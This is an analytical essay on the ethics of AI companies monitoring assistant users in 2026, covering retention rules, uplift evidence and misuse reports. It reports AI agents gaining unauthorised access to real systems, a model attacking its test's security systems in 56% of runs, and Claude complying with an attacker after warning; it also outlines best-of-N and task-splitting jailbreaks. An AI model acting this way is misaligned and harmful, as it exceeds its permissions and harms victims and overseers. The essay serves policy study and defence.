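# The ethics of monitoring AI assistant users when the models' risks are poorly understood

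## What do AI companies record about their users, and what changed in 2026?

An AI assistant is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best-known assistants run on remote servers, so everything a person types into OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude passes through computers that the company or one of its cloud partners controls. Both companies use this access to look for harm. Monitoring means any systematic scanning, storing or reading of users' messages and the assistant's answers for safety purposes.

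Two arguments support the practice. The first is that some people use assistants to harm others, for instance by planning a fraud or writing attack software, which the companies call misuse. The second is that the strongest models are so new that nobody, including their makers, can say with confidence what a determined person could do with them. This second argument justifies monitoring users because of what the company doesn't know, regardless of what those users have done. It became the subject of an open commercial dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic told businesses with a no-storage agreement that it would keep their conversations for 30 days if they used its strongest models.

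### The stages of monitoring

At a briefing in August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). The user could be preparing a break-in or could be a consultant the company hired to test its defences, and the questions would look much the same. Suppose this user sends both questions to Claude.

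While Claude is answering, software called a classifier rates the conversation for signs of a given kind of harm. No person reads it at this stage. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the rating can lead the system to block requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and pass them to another model, Opus 4.8, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a briefing for corporate buyers from the research firm Forrester. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Programmers ask about software weaknesses every day, so a first question about them may well go through.

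The servers then write the request and the answer to disk. Keeping this text after the assistant has served the request is called retention, and it doesn't require anyone to look at the text. OpenAI calls the resulting records abuse monitoring logs. They may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as the classifier's output, according to its developer guide.

Storage lets software review many requests together, still without a person reading them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that scores each variation alone and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. If a pattern looks bad enough, the software flags the conversation or account as possibly breaking the company's rules.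 Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged chat longer, for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

Human review is the first stage at which a person reads the conversation. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read a stored conversation. A small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic gives a flag as an example of a reason for access, so there may be others. The reviewer may also work for another company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the prompts and outputs of Fable 5.1 inside its own systems for human safety review and need not share them with Anthropic.

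A company that concludes a user broke its rules can act against the account. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an outside summary of Anthropic's terms, lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination. The last step is referral, in which the company reports the user to the police or another authority, and people outside the company learn what the user wrote. The summary names child sexual abuse material as one case for referral.

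Nearly all of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, which are good evidence of what the companies commit to doing but not of how often each stage occurs or how well it works.

### What the records are for

In Houze's example the suspect is the user, but monitoring can also target the model. Companies increasingly sell agents, assistants that carry out long tasks on their own with access to files, browsers and other software, and an agent can do damage that nobody asked for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions agents that exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names both misuse by people and misbehaviour by models as dangers. The company had recent cause for concern, having reported on 30 July 2026 three incidents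 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An appendix to its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, which includes both reviewing actions afterwards and using software to block them before they take effect.

A user whom the company suspects of misuse has good reason to resent being monitored, but a bank whose AI agent misbehaves is the likely victim and may welcome the monitoring. Anthropic reports that its business customers already monitor their own staff for insider threats and wanted help extending this to agents.

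Companies also want to learn how people use their products, a purpose less related to danger. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* lists an article about Clio, the company's tool for analysing usage patterns. If a consumer allows it, Anthropic may also keep that person's chats in de-identified form for up to five years to train later models. Business data have more protection from use in training. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. The same stored text could in principle serve all of these purposes, so a good reason to keep it for one does not justify using it for the others.

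### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The claim that nobody knows what a model can do combines several different conditions. One is risk, where a company knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The rerouting of Fable 5 sessions comes close to this, because a session either passes to the other model or does not, and Anthropic has measured how often this happens.

Under uncertainty, a company can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Extortion carried out with an AI assistant is one such outcome. Anthropic's September threat report, as summarised by Help Net Security, documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case shows that such attacks happen, but a company cannot use it to estimate how often, especially for a newly released model.

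Ignorance means that even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The *Risk Report* contains an example in its limitations, where Anthropic acknowledges that a model may be misaligned (may act on aims its makers did not intend) only in particular contexts, and in forms that are harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. No one can list in advance what such a model would do.

### Current retention defaults

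AI companies store the prompts and answers of nearly everyone who uses their assistants. Approved business customers can arrange zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store this data, with stated exceptions. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| Kind of account | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans | Chats stay until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days on back-end systems; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | No ZDR on Free, Go, Plus or Pro; the account's own data settings apply |
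| Business use through the API | Deletion within 30 days; at least 30 days' storage for the strongest models | Abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, longer where the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Approved ZDR customers | No storage after the response; classifier results remain, and flagged text for up to 2 years; the strongest models excluded unless Anthropic authorises it | No customer content in the logs, apart from images that software marks as possible child sexual abuse material |

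Anthropic's business terms are inconsistent about how long it stores API text. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the text is automatically deleted within 30 days, which implies that the company may hold it until then. The newer *API and data retention* says conversation content "is not retained by default", except for the strongest models. Yet it also labels the 30-day setting "Standard data retention" and tells customers who want zero data retention to ask the sales team. On the reading that fits both documents, a business should expect up to 30 days of storage unless it has agreed otherwise.

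Zero data retention (ZDR) has many exceptions. It covers an organisation's calls to the API but not the chat windows that employees use on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, where conversations are kept until someone deletes them or the organisation's own retention period runs out. It also doesn't cover files that a customer uploads or requests sent in batches for later processing. Anthropic explains in its note on ZDR agreements that it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules, even where it keeps no text.

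OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer after written notice. In one version of this arrangement, it stores the content in encrypted form and doesn't let human reviewers see it unless the law requires it. In another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The two companies therefore differed less in the summer of 2026 than the headlines suggested. Anthropic withdrew ZDR for a whole class of models, while OpenAI kept the power to withdraw it for individual customers.

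### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, went on general sale. Anthropic designated both as "covered models", its term for models whose capabilities require additional safeguards, and required 30 days of data storage for their use on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Forrester told its readers that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats, so the change affected only organisations with those agreements, which could keep zero retention by staying on older models.

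Anthropic said that some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. It later added the theft of business customers' credentials, because requests sent with a stolen key can look ordinary one at a time. These are mostly reasons of uncertainty, since the company could describe the attacks but not say how often they would happen. Ignorance is a smaller part of the argument, present where Anthropic calls the rule "a conservative approach" and extends it in advance to future models of similar or greater capability. Anthropic gives no argument for the number 30. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company claims only that it must store data "for a meaningful period of time".

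Customers objected more to who would hold and read their data than to surveillance as such. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to see it. To add Anthropic as a holder of such data, a firm had to notify its clients, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, sets conditions on storing data but does not forbid it outright, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too strong. Anthropic itself reports only that many customers found the models difficult to use under the retention requirement. It also reports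 that the firms it worked with generally understood the case for retention, but this comes from a product announcement and concerns large buyers who had chosen to help with the design.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called retention essential against attacks that span many requests, but predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse across conversations without giving the company access to the text. OpenAI said this would allow it to serve its most advanced models to businesses under ZDR. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic had a similar system on the way. The Stack reported his post but cautioned that the 30-day requirement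 would probably remain.

Anthropic announced the concession on 1 September, along with Fable 5.1. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), business customers would keep the stored records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software would scan them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Competition may explain the timing, since OpenAI had made its own announcement thirteen days earlier. It is a weaker explanation for the idea itself, because members of a banking-security group had by then spent months working on the design with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security.

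The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, though they could choose where. This was more accurate than the coverage in several outlets that described the change as the end of the rule, including Willing's headline, which said Anthropic was dropping it. Part of the confusion comes from Anthropic's terms. The company now calls the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the newer one "EFS ZDR", and under the newer one "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reported that records do exist in the customer's account and may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, in a sealed form that the customer's own staff cannot read directly.

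EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. Customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days but can now store them on their own cloud services, as Bloomberg's Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the models covered by the retention rule, bringing the total to six. The rule did not cover Anthropic's newest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

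In early December, according to its documentation, Anthropic still required 30-day retention for all six models and ruled out Legacy ZDR unless it expressly authorised it. Eligible organisations could use EFS instead. The late-November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* also continued to let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications for a limited time, though Anthropic could change or withdraw the arrangement. On Amazon's platforms it runs until 31 December 2026. Anthropic still applies real-time classifiers and enforces its rules on this traffic, but the requests are not stored for a period in which software could connect one with another.

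This temporary option is hard to reconcile with the reasoning from June. Anthropic called retention essential in August, but from 1 September it let some customers run the same models without it, nearly twelve weeks before any replacement was available. The company may have judged that large, known firms using the models internally posed little danger, in which case the need for storage depends on the customer as well as the model. Or it may have decided that losing those firms would be worse than going without the safeguard for a while. Anthropic's own evidence somewhat weakens the first explanation, because the company had cited stolen enterprise credentials among the forms of misuse that made storing the data necessary.

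## Why would ignorance about a model justify watching its users?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its case for monitoring as a complete argument, but their statements since June 2026 contain most of the parts. In order, the premises are these:

1. Tests before release cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do.
2. Some harms appear only once people use the model, and only to someone who can look across many requests.
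3. Some of these harms would be grave and irreversible.
4. Monitoring would reveal them early enough for the company to act.
5. The alternatives, which are to withhold the model or to disable its riskier abilities, would cost more than monitoring does.

The conclusion is that the company may monitor everyone who uses the model, including people who have given it no reason for suspicion.

The companies conclude only that a possible danger is worth checking for, even though checking burdens users. They therefore avoid the fallacy logicians call an "argument from ignorance", which is taking a claim to be true because nobody has disproved it. But their premises are mostly about facts, while their conclusion is about what a company may do to people. To get from one to the other, they need a moral principle, roughly that people who have done nothing wrong can fairly bear a small intrusion so that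 others escape a large harm. The companies rarely state this principle. Medicine and public health have relied on something like it for decades, which is why defenders of monitoring look there for precedents.

### What tests before release can establish

Tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because a model that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt, more time or better tools. This makes it harder to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, which a company needs if it wants to call the model safe to release without monitoring.

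METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It calls this the model's time horizon. In May 2026 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) counted in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. When a model completes most of these long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit, and the estimate starts to depend on statistical choices. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

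The warning does not measure how dangerous a model is. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) estimated in a January note that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model can therefore exceed the measurable range in one field and still be mediocre in another.

OpenAI had a similar doubt about its model Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

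OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing of the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September.

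OpenAI had settled its doubt in 25 days, before any customer used the model. It found that Astra could break into well-defended systems, so it no longer needed ignorance about the model as a reason to watch users. It had a better reason, because it knew the model had a dangerous ability but did not know what customers intended to do with it. The companies tend to conflate ignorance about the model with ignorance about its users. Testing can reduce the first, but it can't show who will use the model or for what purpose.

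### The evidence from biology

Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could do anyway. The best laboratory evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some, chosen at random, could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off, while the rest had only the internet. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

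The result reassured many people, perhaps more than it should have. So few participants finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Participants with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the data, models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, again with a range that includes no effect.

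A later reanalysis gives a reason to expect newer models to help novices more. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, the original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the obstacle was a lack of practical skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Much of the trouble came from bad advice, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that inexperience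 in the laboratory is weak protection. Both pieces come from SecureBio, so they are not independent of each other.

Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. The AI developer Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its own is in the early stages. It also ran a small desk-based trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Reflection's model Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material help, but it reported a small sample with a significant outlier, which can't establish the absence of an effect. There is evidence that models do help novices with purely digital work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate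 than novices with only the internet.

Laboratory trials are slow to organise. One of the people behind the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that four new frontier models came out while it ran. Companies typically leave only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial needed four people for over a year and cost $1.9 million. The same writer sees finding skilled staff, more than money, as the main obstacle, and proposes running such trials about twice a year. Large studies before release are also possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports one that tested an unreleased model with 527 "red teams" of non-specialists, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

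Even harmless forms of uplift get measured late. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) was published on 30 November, nearly six months after Fable 5 went on sale. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, and those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result for the older Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours.

The first premise is true in 2026, because tests do not currently establish an upper limit on what the strongest models can do. But "cannot" is too strong. Some of the ignorance remains because nobody has yet run the studies that would reduce it.

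### Harms that appear only in use

Two years before the dispute, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) described an "evaluation gap" in which researchers mostly tested models in isolation and could miss problems that arise from how people use them or from several systems acting together. Anthropic bases its case for storage on the narrower claim that some misuse shows only as a pattern across many requests.

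The 2025 laboratory trial suggests what such a pattern might look like. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over the 39 sessions. Someone trying to build a weapon might leave a similar record, with few questions that would stand out alone, which supports the case for storage. But an honest student learning laboratory work would leave much the same record. The trial also lasted eight weeks, so under a 30-day deletion rule the company would have deleted the first weeks' records before the project ended, unless a flag had preserved them.

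Some harms occur before a model has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Monitoring users could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the test itself. Ignorance about what a model will do unasked is primarily a reason to watch the model, and it becomes a reason to watch customers only because the released model acts in their conversations.

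### How grave, and how soon?

An engineered epidemic would count as grave and irreversible. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is informed opinion rather than measurement, and the effect in the 2025 laboratory trial was far smaller than fivefold.

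In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI has direct evidence of dangerous ability, but victims can pay to repair the damage from many attacks. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and stolen secrets can't be made secret again, so the premise of grave and irreversible harm holds for part of the field. It does not hold for ordinary fraud, which Anthropic also lists among the misuse it has seen. The premise therefore supports monitoring for a short list of harms, and companies need another argument for enforcing the rest of their rules this way.

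The time available to detect misuse varies widely between fields. A novice attempting something harmful in a laboratory needs weeks or months, which leaves time for a person to review a flag. An AI agent attacking a network may finish in hours, so software that finds the pattern in stored records the following week helps mainly to ban the account and warn others. For fast harms, a useful safeguard has to act during the task. OpenAI runs such a system on Astra, which checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it midway.

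A ban may also only move the problem elsewhere. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that malicious users can switch to another company's model or use several at once. They can also download a model and run it where no company sees what they type. One company's monitoring therefore prevents harm only to the extent that its model is better than the unmonitored ones. This gives Anthropic a good reason to apply its rule only to its strongest models, and only until equally strong models become freely available.

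### Whether the alternatives cost more

Companies already use the alternatives to monitoring, at least in part. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and paused some training for two weeks. At first, only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests, and on the company's own test of attempts to get around the rules, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved partners.

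The premise therefore overlooks that a company that already restricts and delays its models has options besides monitoring everyone or withholding the model. The company has to show what monitoring adds to those restrictions. It also has to consider the harm to other people. Withholding a model reduces the company's revenue and deprives customers of the model's benefits, whereas users bear most of the loss of privacy from monitoring. A company that weighs these by itself has an obvious incentive to underestimate that loss.

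### Learning from a technology already in use

The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, cities were rebuilt around cars before the full effects of traffic were known.

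Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, and advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer choices they can correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Monitoring helps a company discover mistakes, but it does not ensure that the company can undo them. If a company learns that customers are using a model for extortion, that knowledge is useful only if the company can still restrict the model and is willing to do so. Providers that keep their models on their own servers can restrict them, but a company cannot restrict a model it has already published for download.

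The dilemma applies to monitoring as well. In June 2026 Anthropic could have dropped its storage rule with an announcement. By December the rule covered six models, and customers had begun setting up storage in their own cloud accounts to comply. These investments make the rule harder to remove if it turns out to be useless.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, developed this line of thought in "An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology" (2016), which treats the introduction of a poorly understood technology as an experiment on society. He lists 16 conditions for conducting such an experiment responsibly and derives them from principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The table paraphrases seven of the conditions and compares them with what happened in 2026.

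| Van de Poel's condition | The releases of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks exists | Doubtful: OpenAI learned a good deal about Astra before release, and laboratory trials of 2026 models are still missing |
| Someone monitors data and risks while addressing privacy concerns | Monitoring from the start; storage under customers' control only after they objected |
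| Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to | Possible for models on company servers; OpenAI did pause some work |
| Use grows in deliberate steps | True of Mythos 5 and of Astra's advanced cyber functions; Fable 5 went straight to general sale |
| The people affected know about it | Business customers received notice; third parties mentioned in conversations mostly did not |
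| A democratically legitimate body approves | The companies set the monitoring rules themselves |
| The people affected can withdraw | Customers can choose another model; the possible victims of an attack cannot |

Van de Poel's list is useful here because it puts monitoring and privacy in the same condition. A company that releases a product with uncertain risks fails that condition if it doesn't monitor the product or if it monitors without addressing privacy. The list is limited, though, because van de Poel's experimental subjects are people whom the technology might harm, and the purpose of observing them is to protect them. Users of an AI assistant fit that description, but the company also suspects them.

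### Drug safety surveillance

Drug makers usually test a drug on a few thousand people at most before a regulator approves it. If a reaction occurs at rate *p*, the chance that none of *n* participants has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For large *n*, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a reaction that never appears in a trial of 3,000 people could still affect 1 patient in 1,000, or 2,000 people if two million later take the drug. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approval. In 2001 Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin after such reports linked it to deaths from muscle breakdown. Some regulators also analyse insurance and hospital records, generally without asking each patient for consent.

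The same arithmetic applies to AI. If testers fail to get past a safeguard in 3,000 attempts, an attacker might still succeed once in a thousand, and attackers can automate their attempts. The formula is also more likely to understate the risk for AI than for drugs, because it assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones, and attackers deliberately search for prompts that work.

In other respects, the analogy with drug surveillance fails. Surveillance of a new drug adds to evidence from trials that an independent regulator has already judged adequate, whereas laboratory trials with the 2026 models have not finished. Patients in a drug safety database are also possible victims, and nobody reads their records to decide whether to punish them. An AI user's record may lead to the loss of their account or a visit from the police. The analogy fits better when monitoring targets the model's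 own conduct, as when a bank wants to know whether its AI agent has acted improperly. The customer is then in roughly the same position as the patient.

### Public health surveillance

Public health comes closer, because it monitors people for the sake of others. Doctors in most countries must report certain infectious diseases, often with the patient's name, whether or not the patient agrees. The *WHO guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance* (2017) state that people are obliged to contribute when officials need reliable and complete data and the relevant protections are in place, and that informed consent is then not ethically required. One reason is that people who opted out would probably differ from the rest, and officials might overlook an outbreak among them.

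The WHO's reasoning is the best available support for the companies' unstated principle, and it applies with some force to AI. If users could decline monitoring with one click, anyone planning an attack would do so, so a safety measure of this kind might have to be compulsory.

The same guidelines, however, conflict with some of what AI companies do with their records. They advise against sharing identifiable data with agencies that are likely to use them to take action against individuals, or for purposes unrelated to public health. AI companies take action against individuals when they ban users or report them to the police, and this is part of the purpose of monitoring for misuse. Health officials also restrict individuals, for instance by isolating a person with a dangerous infection, but they do so under public law, usually with a right of appeal, and without accusing the person of wrongdoing.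 The WHO also addresses mainly governments, which owe citizens an explanation in a way that a company does not. Finally, a conversation with an assistant may contain anything, whereas a disease report contains a few defined facts.

### Three objections

Critics can object that if ignorance plus a possible catastrophe justifies monitoring, it seems to justify monitoring every new means of communication and thought. Nobody knew everything that people would do with the telephone or encrypted messaging, for example, and some of those uses were terrible. The same worry applies to precautionary principles and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which a later section discusses.

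Defenders can reply that the argument's other premises limit it to cases where there is evidence of unusual capability and a specific grave harm, and where monitoring would help. De Mello Barreto suggests how a law might enforce those limits. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and the police could not use the data for anything else. He draws on the US law that makes banks keep transaction records, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1974 partly because the records covered specific categories of transaction. This reply works for the scope of monitoring but less well for its duration. Each new model brings new ignorance about its risks, and Anthropic has announced that its rule will extend to future models of similar capability. If each release justifies monitoring again, monitoring can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. To avoid that,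 a company would have to say what evidence would lead it to stop.

Another objection is that the company is to blame for its own ignorance, because it chose the release date. It would know more if it had waited six months and paid for trials, and people who create a hazard can't normally shift the burden of managing it onto others. Companies answer that a rival would have released a similar model anyway, and that some facts emerge only in use. Both points have some truth, though the 25 days that OpenAI spent on Astra suggest that a company can learn from even a short delay. METR's post on the biology trial allows for testing after release only where a company can still tighten its safeguards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely.

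A simpler answer is also available: a company that released a model too early still has to look out for misuse, just as a driver who carelessly causes a crash still has to help the injured. That seems right, so the objection does not defeat the case for monitoring, though it does affect who should pay for it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic does not charge for the system itself, but customers who store the records in their own accounts pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and moving the data. By analogy with the driver, Anthropic should pay those charges.

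The remaining objection is that companies that monitor because they need to learn should be able to report what they have learned. Information is useful to a decision-maker only if some possible finding would change the decision. A company that would keep the same rule whatever it found in the records is not using them to learn, and it would have to defend the monitoring as policing. Anthropic defends its 30-day rule by citing "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", but it does not say how many cases it discovered only because it had stored conversations.

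Companies can fairly reply that detailed reports would teach attackers what to avoid. This justifies withholding methods, but totals would reveal little, and a company could show the rest to an outside reviewer in confidence. OpenAI has publicly described one example of what it learned from monitoring. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been taking. In this test, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none, a result that could have delayed a release. But the test came from watching a model during OpenAI's own evaluation. To justify the 30-day rule, Anthropic needs a comparable result from customers' conversations. If a year of storage turns up nothing that a request-by-request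 classifier would have missed, Anthropic will have to drop the rule or find another reason for it.

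## Does monitoring find the misuse it looks for?

The main public evidence that monitoring works comes from threat reports, in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe people who misused their assistants and lost their accounts. The reports leave little doubt that the companies find some serious misuse. It is harder to judge how much they miss, because each company chooses which cases to publish and cannot report misuse it did not detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls these cases the most notable and novel it found, and warns that they are not typical.

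A striking case of misuse may be weak evidence that monitoring works. The company may have closed the account because an outsider tipped it off, or only after the attacker had taken the data. The strength of the evidence depends on how the company noticed the misuse, how much harm came first and whether anyone else has checked the company's claims.

### The published cases

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers targeted about 30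 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This is the best public support for the claim that some misuse shows only across many requests. By then, however, the attackers had already broken into several organisations and extracted data. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security companies look for the same attackers.

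The 2026 report includes such traces for many of its cases. One case concerns GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, which independently supports part of the account. Anthropic does not explain how it noticed the group, so the discovery could have come from classifiers, stored conversations or information from another company.

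Anthropic is clearer about how a case from May 2026 began. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic reports no resulting harm and does not claim that the scientists intended any. It withholds the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement that the work was worrying.

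Both sides of the 2026 dispute could cite this case. The alert came from a real-time classifier, before the 30-day storage rule existed. But the platform also used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its requests, and after the ban its customers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. This gives Anthropic a concrete reason to distrust some of these arrangements, although the company published the case three months after imposing the storage rule and had an interest in defending that rule.

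Outsiders sometimes alert a company to misuse. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian-run operation that was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. By then the station was broadcasting the material daily. In another case, the firm Gambit Security made public a series of attacks on the Mexican government that began in December 2025 and lasted about a month (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). According to Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026), the attackers took more than 150 gigabytes of data from ten agencies and a financial institution. A news account quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* adds that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent and then complied. Anthropic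 investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Its software may have flagged the accounts earlier, but it did not prevent the theft.

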